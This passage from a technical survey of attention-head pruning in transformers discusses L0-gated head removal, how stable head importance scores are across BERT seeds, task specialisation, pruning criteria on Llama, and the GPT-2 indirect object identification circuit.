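The low-confidence head that ranked first in the first layer attended to rare words, and every model had such a head. In the subtitle models, among sentences with at least one token outside the 500 most common, it attended most to the rarest token in 66% and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it attended most to one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of such sentences. Voita and colleagues set no threshold for classifying a head as a rare-word head.

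These roles were found by looking mainly at heads that ranked highly for relevance. This method itself creates some link between relevance and having a role, because a low-ranked head with a different but equally regular pattern would have no label. Pruning provides a separate test. If the unlabelled heads do something vital that is hard to recognise, removing them should damage the translations.

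### Gates that training can close

Voita and colleagues put a gate gₕ on every encoder head and used gradient descent to learn which gates to close. The training loss has to include a penalty for open gates, or nothing would push them towards zero. The natural penalty is the L₀ norm, the number of gates that are not zero.

Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly. If a gate falls from 0.30 to 0.29, the number of non-zero gates stays the same, so the derivative is zero. The count changes only when a gate reaches zero, where it jumps and has no derivative. Penalising the sum of the gates' values would give a usable gradient, but it would also shrink the gates of useful heads. Training could also lower this sum without changing the model's output, by halving a gate and doubling the head's output matrix.

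Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, had solved this problem by making the gates random. The penalty is then the expected number of non-zero gates, which is the sum of the probabilities that each gate is not zero. Probabilities can change smoothly, so this penalty has a gradient. A gate that is always either 0 or 1, like a coin flip, would still cause trouble for the main loss, because a slightly different bias usually leaves the outcome of the flip unchanged. Louizos and colleagues needed a gate that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also land in between. Their Hard Concrete distribution produces one in four steps:

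1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), which also lies between 0 and 1. The number log α belongs to the gate, and raising it makes s larger. The number β controls how strongly s is pushed towards the two ends.
3. Stretch s so that its range extends slightly beyond 0 and 1, for example from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The result is the gate's value.

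With β = 0.5, the stretch from −0.1 to 1.1 and log α = 0, drawing u = 0.1 gives s ≈ 0.01. Stretching turns this into about −0.09, so the gate is 0. Drawing u = 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5, and u = 0.9 gives a gate of 1. Changing log α changes how likely each outcome is:

| log α | Gate exactly 0 | In between | Gate exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| 0 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% |

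All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on the gate's settings. For a given u that leads to an in-between value, the gate is a smooth function of log α, and backpropagation can compute how a small change in log α would have affected the loss. Draws that end at exactly 0 or 1 provide no gradient, but other draws do. The probability that the gate is non-zero has an exact formula, so the penalty needs no sampling:

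P(g ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

Here γ and ζ are the ends of the stretched range, −0.1 and 1.1 in the example.

Louizos and colleagues designed the gates for individual weights, but pointed out that a group of weights can share one, and in their experiments they gated whole neurons and feature maps. Voita and colleagues gave one gate to each head and trained the model on this objective:

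L(θ, φ) = translation loss(θ, φ) + λ Σₕ P(gₕ ≠ 0)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights and φ for the settings of the gates. In a blog post about the work, Voita explains that training sets the gates by adjusting log α. The constant λ sets the penalty for each head whose gate is open, so training tends to close a gate if doing so raises the translation loss by less than about λ.

They started from a fully trained translation model, added the gates, and continued training, drawing new gate values for each batch. Almost every gate ended up nearly always closed or nearly always open. They attribute this to the noise in the drawn values, since a gate in the middle range passes a different random value to the later layers on every batch. After training, they could therefore fix each gate at 0 or 1 and treat the result as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

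Training with several values of λ gives models of several sizes, but λ sets the size only indirectly. When Li and colleagues applied the method to BERT, raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11. Sometimes a higher λ left more heads, and no value, however small, kept more than 117 of the 144. Their own method instead fixes the number of heads, K, in advance. It adds random noise to a learned score for each head and keeps the K heads with the highest totals. Training uses a softened version of this choice so that gradients can pass through it.

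### The heads that survived

On WMT, Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads of the English-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On the subtitle data, they pruned all but four and lost 0.25 BLEU. Four heads can cover at most four of the six encoder layers, so at least two layers had no attention left and could no longer move information between English positions.

They then labelled the remaining heads of the subtitle model by role at several stages of pruning. With 17 heads left, every role they had identified was still present, and pruning generally removed the heads with recognisable roles last. They concluded that these specialised heads contribute most to the model's translations and that the others are largely redundant.

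When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads, training removed encoder self-attention heads first and kept more encoder-decoder heads than any other type. Michel and colleagues found the same order of importance. Within the decoder, self-attention heads tended to survive in the lower layers and encoder-decoder heads in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that the lower layers mostly model the Russian text written so far, while the higher ones bring in the English sentence. *Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an English-German model pruned with another kind of trainable gate kept 38% of its heads and lost 0.18 BLEU.

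These losses are far smaller than those of Michel and colleagues, whose English-French model fell from 36 to around 30 BLEU after they pruned 80% of its encoder self-attention heads. The models and languages differ, and learned gates choose heads better than the gradient score does. But Voita and colleagues also kept training the weights while the gates removed heads, which Michel and colleagues had avoided.

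### How much of the result comes from retraining

In the encoder experiments, Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the work of the pruned heads. The rest of the encoder still could, because its weights continued to change. In the invented model with heads A, B and C, neuron N needs a total of 5 to produce "are", and no single head writes that much; A writes only 2. If the weights can change, training can raise A's output to 5 on plural prompts, and B and C can then be pruned. The pruned model answers every prompt correctly with one head, although the original needed two.

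Li and colleagues measured this effect by also training the weights and the selection together. With frozen weights, their method had needed 24 heads to keep BERT above 70% on MultiNLI and their German-English model above 20 BLEU. When the weights were trained too, BERT reached about 80% with 12 heads, 5.5 points below the full model, and the German-English model reached about 30 BLEU with four. Much of what pruning appears to show about spare heads therefore reflects how well training can make up for their removal.

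When fewer than 16 heads remained in the German-English model, none of them were encoder self-attention heads. Voita and colleagues had found the positional, syntactic and rare-word roles in encoder self-attention heads, yet a retrained model could translate reasonably well without any of them. The original model may still have used these heads. When the weights can change during pruning, the heads that survive are the ones worth keeping at a given size, and they may differ from the ones the original model used.

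Voita and colleagues found that functions "drifted" to other heads during pruning. As heads were removed, some positional heads began to track syntactic relations too, and a few of the surviving heads ended up with several roles. This complicates the finding that specialised heads are pruned last, because they labelled the survivors by what each one did in the pruned model. A head that had no role at first but acquired one during pruning would count as a specialised head that survived. To show that the original specialised heads survive, one would have to label each surviving head by its role before pruning.

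Later studies of GPT-2 and Llama 3 avoid the problem by freezing the model and training only the gates. This compresses the model less, but the remaining heads still have their original weights.

### Small models trained from scratch

If a model with few heads translates well, the reason might be that pruning found the important ones, or simply that translation doesn't require many heads. To separate these explanations, Voita and colleagues trained new models from random weights, with exactly as many heads in each layer as the pruned models had:

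| Data | Heads kept, of 144 | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (full model: 29.6) | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| OpenSubtitles (full model: 32.4) | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The pruned models did better in every comparison, by up to half a point. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few. This is plausible, but the pruned models also inherited their other weights, including the MLP blocks, from a fully trained model, and had been trained for longer overall. Labelling the small models' heads in the same way would test the explanation more directly.

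The WMT model trained from scratch with 26 heads came within 1.2 BLEU of the full model. Since a network with few heads can learn most of the task anyway, a good score after heavy pruning is weak evidence that the original model relied on only a few heads. A small network's ability to learn the task can't explain the half a BLEU point gained by starting from the large model.

### Attention patterns are only half of a head

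All three roles describe where a head attends, but what the head adds to the residual stream also depends on its matrices Wᵥ and Wₒ. The criteria would give the same label to two heads that both attend from verbs to their subjects, even if the heads copied different information. One might copy whether the subject is singular or plural, which a Russian verb needs for agreement, while the other copies the subject's meaning.

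Leaving out the end-of-sentence marker weakens the connection further, because a head could put 90% of its attention on the marker and still count as syntactic if most of the remaining 10% went to the right word. This matters less for the positional heads, which on average put over 80% of their attention on a single token.

Pruning fills part of this gap, because a head that survives must be writing something the pruned model can use. But it doesn't show that the head is useful because it tracks syntax. One could test this by fixing the head's attention on the related word found by the parser, leaving Wᵥ and Wₒ unchanged, and checking whether BLEU drops. If it doesn't, attending to that word is enough for the head to make its contribution. If it does, the head was also getting something useful when it attended to other words, which its syntactic role counts as misses.

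### Retraining as the goal

Voita and colleagues retrained their model to keep its translations good while heads were being pruned. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains a model to change where a behaviour happens. Circuits found in ordinary models often contain hundreds of connections, too many to check exhaustively, so Senthil Kumar trains the model to run a chosen behaviour through fewer connections.

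The method removes edges instead of heads, replacing each removed edge's normal activation with a corrupted one. Starting from the full model, it repeats four steps. First, it uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge, averaging them over several points between a graph with its edges removed and one with them intact. Averaging reduces the error a single derivative makes when the loss is nearly flat. Second, it removes the 30% of edges with the smallest estimated effects. Third, it trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's frozen matrices, until the output through the remaining edges resembles the original model's. Fourth, it checks the result on held-out data. If task accuracy has fallen by more than 0.05, or the model has become more than 5% worse at predicting other text, it undoes the round and tries removing fewer edges.

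Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight language models, from GPT-2 Small to one with 4 billion parameters. The behaviours were indirect object identification (completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"), subject-verb agreement, continuing a repeated pattern, and filling in argument names in Python documentation. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the one found by a leading published method that leaves the weights unchanged. The published method's circuits were 8.1 times as large on average. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit had 58 edges, while an equally accurate circuit found without changing the weights had 256.

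The most informative control for judging the work of Voita and colleagues repeats the search with the same ranking, cuts and stopping rule, but freezes the weights and skips the adapter training. This left a larger circuit in 29 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so nearly all of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from searching it better.

Several other controls rule out simpler explanations:

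- Training the adapter without removing any edges left the behaviour spread over as many edges as before.
- Removing edges in random order gave circuits about 50 times as large, and removing the strongest first failed on the first cut.
- With every edge closed, accuracy was at or below chance, so the adapter hadn't learned to do the task on its own.
- Moving the circuit's final connections to other heads in the same layers reduced accuracy to chance or below in 30 of 32 cases.
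- Condensing one behaviour made that behaviour 2 to 16 times easier to locate, depending on which it was, and typically left the other three unchanged.

In a further comparison, the closest to the method of Voita and colleagues, Senthil Kumar trained gates and the adapter together under an L₀ penalty, with no cycle of cutting and repair. In 20 of the 32 combinations, no setting produced a circuit that preserved both the behaviour and the model's general ability. This may be partly because most combinations were tried with only five settings. Where joint training worked, it sometimes pruned much further. It reduced the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small to five edges. An earlier study had assigned roles to 26 heads in the original model's circuit, so the five-edge circuit can't fully explain how the original model did the task.

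It is harder to settle whether the condensed circuits describe the original model. The adapter learns to match the original's outputs, but it could compute them differently. Senthil Kumar found that the condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original on 96.5% of test examples in the median run. In the median combination, all of its edges already belonged to the larger circuit found in the unmodified model, compared with 8% expected by chance. But the computation an edge carries can change even if the edge stays in place. The adapted models had also changed in other ways. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by a median of 9% on a set of Wikipedia articles.

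Senthil Kumar compared the condensed circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small with the published one. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, and 17 of them are among the 26 with known roles. In the published account, some of these heads signal which name to avoid. Senthil Kumar changed this signal and checked whether the answer flipped as the account predicts. It flipped in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2 Small, which the account was written to explain. Circuit size may account for some of the difference. Still, the simplest reading is that the original model has other ways to reach the answer and that condensation removed them, which makes the condensed circuit easier to understand but a less complete picture of the original model.

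## BERT fine-tuning: whether importance scores are stable and track function

If an importance score reveals something about a model, it should pick out much the same heads when someone repeats the experiment. BERT is convenient for checking this because researchers all start from the same pretrained weights. They fine-tune the model for a task by adding a small classifier with random starting weights and training everything on labelled examples. Changing the random seed changes the classifier's starting weights but not the task or the pretrained weights. A head that matters because of what it learned about language during pretraining should therefore score as important with every seed.

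Most of the experiments use tasks from GLUE, a collection of nine English datasets that includes MultiNLI. In MRPC and QQP, the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing; in RTE, whether one text implies another; in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question; and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

### Removing heads at random

The simplest baseline for any importance ranking is pruning heads at random. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, found that randomly removing a large fraction of the heads in Transformer and BERT models had limited effect on accuracy.

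They also tested claims from earlier studies that a head's importance depends on its location in the model. In the Transformer models, pruning the heads reported as important was no worse than pruning others. In BERT, pruning the bottom layers, which supposedly matter more, was no worse than pruning the top ones. Location did matter in another way, since pruning worked better when it spared the middle layers and avoided consecutive ones.

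These results undermine rules based on location, but not necessarily scores measured for each head. Budhraja and colleagues also found that, during fine-tuning, the remaining heads compensated for the pruned ones about equally. The same kind of compensation made the heads that survived pruning in Voita and colleagues' study hard to interpret.

*Greedy-Gnorm* compares its gradient-based ranking with many random selections at each pruning level, in BERT and three related models, and finds that the ranking's advantage over random removal grows as more heads are removed. If a ranking beats random removal only after most heads are gone, it may do little more than protect a few essential heads, and the order of the rest may be close to arbitrary.

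### Which heads survive when the seed changes

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned BERT on all nine GLUE tasks with five seeds each, then pruned every model while keeping at least 90% of its full performance. They used the head importance score and extended it to whole MLP blocks. Each round removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one MLP block, then recomputed the scores. When they could no longer prune both together within the 90% limit, they pruned heads alone and then MLP blocks alone.

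They measured agreement between seeds with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when runs agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely. For the surviving heads, kappa was low, between 0.15 and 0.32 depending on the task. If half the heads survive each run, two random selections would treat a head the same way (keeping it in both runs or removing it in both) 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.15 corresponds to about 58% agreement, and 0.32 to 66%.

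Prasanna and colleagues conclude that which heads survive pruning depends more on the random starting weights than on how useful particular pretrained heads are for the task. This is partly because most heads had low scores at any point in the pruning, and removing any one of them would have worked about equally well. A small change in the scores could therefore change which heads survived.

Kappa can be low even when some heads survive every run. Suppose pruning always keeps the same 20 of BERT's 144 heads and picks another 52 at random from the other 124. Two runs would agree on 58% of heads, for a kappa of about 0.16. Prasanna and colleagues found components that survived with all five seeds. For most tasks, these held only about 10–26% of the model's weights, yet networks made of them alone lost about 10 points on average. This fits a ranking that is fairly reliable for the most important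 components and close to arbitrary for the rest.

Fine-tuning with another seed produces different weights, so the disagreement may reflect real differences in which heads matter in each model. It could also arise because the score is too noisy to rank heads consistently, even within one model.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the second possibility. It describes CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. In one experiment, the researchers left each model unchanged and reran a gradient-based method on three different samples of data. The components selected in both runs of a pair made up 80–92% of those selected in either, across six language models and two tasks. Each run kept about 70% of the components, so the same overlap for two random selections would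 be about 54%. Prasanna and colleagues used different models and a different score, but this result suggests that much of the disagreement in BERT comes from fine-tuning rather than from noise in the data.

### Retraining what pruning discarded

Prasanna and colleagues also asked whether the discarded components were useless. They took this question from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains smaller subnetworks that can match its accuracy when trained alone.

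For each task, they compared the surviving "good" subnetwork with two others of the same size: a random one and a "bad" one, built from discarded components before any surviving ones. They reset each subnetwork to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. The random subnetworks mostly did about as well as the good ones. Even the bad ones averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, similar to two older recurrent networks (0.66 and 0.68). A BERT with random weights, pruned to the same size as the bad subnetworks, averaged only 0.52, so the bad subnetworks benefited from pretraining.

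The bad subnetwork failed on some tasks despite its average score. It scored 0.80 on MultiNLI but 0.67 on MRPC, slightly below the 0.68 that comes from always giving the more common answer.

The bad subnetworks also contained many components that had survived pruning. Most good subnetworks were larger than half the model, so the discarded parts were too few to fill another of the same size. If 9 of 12 MLP blocks survive, for example, the bad subnetwork contains the three discarded blocks and six of the survivors. The success of the bad subnetworks is therefore weaker evidence that the discarded components are useful than it first appears.

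The choice of subnetwork mattered more when Prasanna and colleagues removed individual weights, starting with the smallest. Random subnetworks then did worse than good ones, and the bad ones averaged 0.51. One reason may be that a bad subnetwork of this kind contains mostly small weights, whereas a discarded head still has its large weights.

All these comparisons test whether a component can help to learn the task, not whether the fine-tuned model was using it.

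### Whether surviving heads track language

Voita and colleagues found that heads with recognisable roles survived longest in their translation models. Prasanna and colleagues checked whether the BERT heads that survived with every seed also had recognisable roles. They trained a small image classifier to sort attention maps into five patterns, such as a diagonal (attention to neighbouring words) or vertical stripes (attention to punctuation and special tokens). They treated only the fifth pattern, a catch-all called "heterogeneous", as possible evidence of a non-trivial linguistic function.

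Whether a head belonged to this category was almost uncorrelated with whether it survived every run. The correlation was 0.015, or 0.025 after adjusting the attention weights for the size of the vectors the head moves.

The conflict with Voita and colleagues' findings is smaller than it looks. Their positional heads, which often ranked highest in their layers, would produce diagonal patterns and be classed here as having no interesting function. Many of the important BERT heads were also diagonal. The heterogeneous category is also a poor proxy for syntax, because it can include heads with no clear role. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that heads survive pruning in BERT mainly because they track syntax.

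### Important heads on related tasks

If heads are important because of what they do, similar tasks should rely on similar heads. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, tested this with a score based on attention weights. For one layer of BERT, they multiply all the attention weights by a number α and raise α to 1 in 20 equal steps. At each step they compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to every attention weight. A weight's attribution is its normal value times the average gradient:

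Attr(Aₕ) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα

Here A contains the attention weights of all heads in the layer, Aₕ contains those of head h, F is the probability of the right answer, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. A head's importance is its largest attribution on each example, averaged over 200 held-out examples, so one pair of tokens can determine a head's score on an example.

Like Senthil Kumar's edge scores, this average is more reliable than a single gradient when the loss is nearly flat. With only 10% of its heads left, BERT got about 60% of MultiNLI examples right when heads were pruned by this score and about 40% when they were pruned by the head importance score (chance is a third). Overall, Hao and colleagues describe the two scores as competitive.

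The researchers found that the heads' importance scores correlated strongly between RTE, MRPC and MultiNLI, which all ask how two texts relate. The heads that mattered for SST-2, a sentiment task, differed from those that mattered for RTE and MRPC. They concluded that fine-tuning adapts the same subset of heads for similar tasks.

Prasanna and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they compared the heads that survived pruning for different tasks. MRPC and QNLI shared over half of their surviving heads, more than expected by chance. But MRPC's surviving heads overlapped less with those for QQP, which is also a paraphrase task, than with those for MultiNLI.

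Part of this disagreement may come from the use of different measures. A correlation between scores depends heavily on the few heads with very high scores, while the overlap between sets of surviving heads counts every head equally, including many whose survival is nearly random. The same models could therefore show a strong correlation but only a modest overlap.

The correlations could also arise because RTE, MRPC and MultiNLI all give the model two texts, while SST-2 gives it one. The shared heads may compare texts in general rather than do anything specific to entailment or paraphrase.

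### Removing the top heads for each task

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (a different group from Li, Cotterell and Sachan), ran a more direct test. They trained one BERT model on five tasks at once: MultiNLI, QQP, QNLI, SST-2 and AG News, which involves sorting news by topic. They computed the head importance score for each task, removed the top 30% of heads for one task at a time, and measured accuracy on all five. They also removed a random 30% as a control. Here are the accuracies in per cent, with the results for the other four tasks' heads averaged:

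| Heads removed | MultiNLI | QQP | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 87.6 | 90.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Random 30% | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| Top 30% for another task | 64.3 | 74.0 | 66.4 | 90.5 | 85.5 |
| Top 30% for this task | 58.2 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 80.0 | 82.5 |

The score identifies heads that matter, since removing the top-scoring 30% does far more damage than removing a random 30%. Performance on every task also fell most when that task's own top heads were removed, which is the best evidence in these studies that the score tracks function.

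But on every task except AG News, removing another task's top heads did 69–76% as much damage as removing the task's own, so most of the damage wasn't specific to the task. For AG News, the figure was 28%. Li and Subramani later found a similar lack of specificity in circuits.

Li and colleagues measure specialisation with a dissociation score. The score is the share of the full model's accuracy on a task that remains after removing other tasks' top heads, minus the share that remains after removing the task's own top heads. In the five-task model it averaged about 7%, below the 10% they require for a distinct case. Models trained on only two tasks gave somewhat stronger results. All ten pairs of tasks had positive scores, and four exceeded 10% in BERT. The average over the ten pairs was 13.4% for RoBERTa and 10.9% for DeBERTa, two models similar to BERT.

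When Li and colleagues froze BERT and trained only the classifiers, most dissociation scores were small, so specialisation seems to develop largely during fine-tuning. That would also help explain the variation between seeds, because a task could come to depend on different heads in different runs.

They then checked the effect of input format. In BERT, pairs of tasks with different formats had an average dissociation score of 12.7%, compared with 3.0% for pairs with the same format. To separate format from content, they turned AG News into a two-text task in which the model judges whether two news items share a topic. Its dissociation from QNLI (10.1% before the change and 10.6% after) and from SST-2 hardly changed. They conclude that task similarity matters more than format.

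The accuracies suggest that format matters more than the dissociation score indicates. Removing QNLI's top heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the original AG News task but by 29.9 points on the two-text version. Removing the task's own top heads lowered it by 8.2 and 38.3 points. The two-text version therefore depends far more than the original on heads that also matter for QNLI. The dissociation score does not reflect this because it subtracts one accuracy drop from the other, and both drops grew by about the same amount. The correlations Hao and colleagues found may well come partly from the need to compare two texts.

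Another way to test a ranking is to train only the top-ranked components and compare the result with training a random set. During the last 10% of training, Li and colleagues let each task update only its own top 30% of heads. BERT's average GLUE score rose from 82.6 to 83.4, while a random 30% gave 82.7. In larger language models, Seth and colleagues found that training only the top-ranked 30% of components gave almost exactly the same accuracy as training a random 30%, averaged over 16 combinations of model and ranking method.

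### Why scores go stale

Li and colleagues removed all the top heads at once, using scores from the complete model. They consider their estimates of specialisation lower bounds and suggest that removing heads in stages might reveal more of it.

Removing one head can greatly change another's score. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the margin between the right and wrong answers' logits, and the rest of the model subtracts 4. With both heads, the margin is 6, the model is confident, and each head's score is only about 0.012. If one is removed, the margin falls to 1 and the other's score rises to about 1.34, over a hundred times as high. A ranking from the complete model would still place the remaining head near the bottom, even though removing it too would lower the margin to −4 and make the model give the wrong answer.

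Prasanna and colleagues found that 22% of heads remained when they pruned heads alone, compared with 49% when they pruned heads and MLP blocks together. They suggest that a model with fewer MLP blocks has to rely more on its heads.

*Greedy-Gnorm* reports that deleting a single head changes gradients in other layers as well as its own, so its method removes one head at a time and recomputes the remaining heads' scores after each removal. A head's score is the product of the sizes of the gradients for its query, key and value matrices, and the head with the lowest score is removed first. With fewer than 20% of its heads left, a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of financial texts still had an accuracy of 90.1%, down from 96.8%. Removing the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, which supports the ranking.

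It is less clear how much recomputing the scores helped. The main comparison method ranked heads once, by how widely they spread their attention, so the two methods differed in their score as well as in whether they updated it. Running the new score without updates would separate the two effects. Recomputing also takes more computation, since it requires a new set of gradients for each head removed.

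*Entropy Meets Importance* gives a different explanation for the sudden collapse that often follows heavy pruning. It examines BERT heads that the head importance score removes just as accuracy on SST-2 collapses. Some of these heads paid close attention to words that reveal the sentiment of a review, while some of the surviving heads attended mostly to uninformative tokens. The proposed remedy is a combined score:

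combined score = α · importance + (1 − α) · (1 − entropy)

Entropy is low when a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens. The method rescales the importance score and the entropy to between 0 and 1, and tunes α for each task and pruning level. It improves model quality by up to 15.2% over the importance score alone. Some of this gain may come from the tuning, because it can choose an α close to 1, which almost restores the original ranking, or any other value that performs better.

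Stale scores could also explain this observation. A head that attends to sentiment words may score low while other heads provide the same information, then become essential once those heads are pruned. Recomputing the scores just before the collapse would help distinguish the two explanations. If the heads that attend to sentiment words still ranked low, the problem would be the score itself.

### Pruning criteria compared on Llama

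Seth and colleagues compared several ranking methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Each method removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks. The Taylor criterion, like the head importance score, uses a first-order estimate of the change in loss. Magnitude ranks components by the size of their weights. The circuit methods score components by their effect on a chosen behaviour.

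| Criterion | Type | BoolQ accuracy (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 75.5 | 11 |
| Taylor | gradient | 77.5 | 94 |
| IBCircuit | circuit | 74.4 | 156 |
| EAP-GP | circuit | 70.0 | 56 |
| EAP | circuit | 65.4 | 90 |
| EAP-IG | circuit | 43.1 | 36 |
| Random | control | 39.2 | about 340,000 |
| CD-T | circuit | 37.9 | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | weights | 37.8 | 3,335 |
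| Wanda | weights and inputs | 37.8 | about 13,000 |

Seth and colleagues report accuracy as a share of the full model's, so the 50.1% they say magnitude pruning retains is an actual accuracy of 37.8%. Random guessing would get about 50%, and five of the nine pruned models scored below that.

Taylor did best on BoolQ, but pruning with it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. EAP-IG gave the lowest perplexity of any pruned model, but its BoolQ accuracy was below chance. A ranking can therefore identify the components that matter for one measure and miss those that matter for another.

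Circuit methods can work well for pruning, but a method whose circuit reproduces the model's behaviour doesn't necessarily rank components well for pruning. Across ten methods, those whose circuits were more faithful when tested with corrupted activations tended to preserve less accuracy after pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result covers one model, one task and one seed, and Seth and colleagues warn against treating it as a general estimate. In their wider experiments, the correlation changed sign from task to task.

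Random removal severely damaged performance in the Llama experiment, whereas removing a random 30% of heads lowered BERT's scores by at most 5.2 points in the five-task experiment. The Llama experiment also removed MLP blocks and used only one seed, so an unlucky selection may have contributed. Either way, a random baseline from one model is a poor guide to another, so each pruning experiment needs its own.

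### What a ranking has to beat

A ranking of heads should count as a finding about the model only if removing its top heads does more damage than removing nearly all random sets of the same size, and removing its bottom heads does less. The remaining weights should stay unchanged during this test, because retraining can hide the difference. Each random set should also take as many heads from each layer as the ranked set does. Budhraja and colleagues found that sparing the middle layers helps, so a ranking could beat unmatched random sets just by sparing those layers, even if its order within each layer were arbitrary.

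Passing this test shows that the heads matter, but not that they matter specifically for the task. To establish that, we would need to see that removing them hurts the task more than removing the heads ranked highest for other tasks with the same input format.

Recomputing the ranking of heads on new samples of data is enough to show which ones a single fine-tuned model relies on. A claim about how BERT in general performs a task requires fine-tuning again with other seeds and comparing the number of heads that survive pruning in every run with the number expected by chance. If half of BERT's 144 heads survive each of five runs, four or five would be expected to survive all five by chance. If 20 do, most of them probably belong to a stable core, and the claim should cover only those heads.

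WNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, shows how misleading a single run can be. Its training and test examples include similar sentences with opposite labels, and BERT does not learn a consistent pattern. Prasanna and colleagues report that pruning can remove the entire model without breaking their 90% rule, and that the surviving components are completely different in each run. The importance score still ranks every head, so someone who ran only one seed could easily mistake that ranking for a real result.

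## GPT-2 small: importance scores tested against known circuits

Nobody knew which heads BERT used for each task, so researchers in the BERT experiments could compare a ranking of heads only with another ranking or with random choices. For a few behaviours of GPT-2 Small, researchers have since traced the computation by hand from the prompt to the predicted word. If the circuits they found are right, a good importance score should pick out the components in them.

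### The indirect object identification task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the best-known of these circuits, which performs indirect object identification (IOI), in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

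Ranking the right name above one other name is an easy standard, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets only 79.7% of IOI prompts right, probably because the paper also counts an answer as wrong when a third word gets the highest probability.

Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its mean output over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names, so no name is repeated.

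### What the 26 heads do

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. For the prompt about Mary and John, they work like this:

| Head type | Number | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals a repeat, and where the name first appeared |
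| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | takes over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching, which changes only what one head sends to one later component. They take the head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names and pass it directly to the chosen component. They hold all other heads at their normal outputs while computing what that component would receive, then run the rest of the model with this one altered input. If the logit difference falls, the path between the head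 and the component matters for the task.

Patching the paths that lead directly to the logits identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the name movers (layer first, both numbers counted from zero). Their attention to the correct name averages 0.59. To check what they copy, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This check covers what a head copies, whereas Voita and colleagues had labelled heads only by where they attend.

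The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head's attention is computed by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position the head can attend to. Path patching into the name movers' queries revealed the four S-inhibition heads, and patching into the values of those heads revealed the duplicate token and induction heads.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the place where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, in which one signal was reversed or scrambled and the other was intact. The results roughly fit a sum:

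logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position signal + 0.99 · name signal

Each signal is 1 when intact, −1 when reversed, and 0 for a random name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now gave "John" the higher probability. The heads therefore transmit mostly position information.

An importance score could have ranked all these heads correctly without revealing any of this.

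### How complete the circuit is

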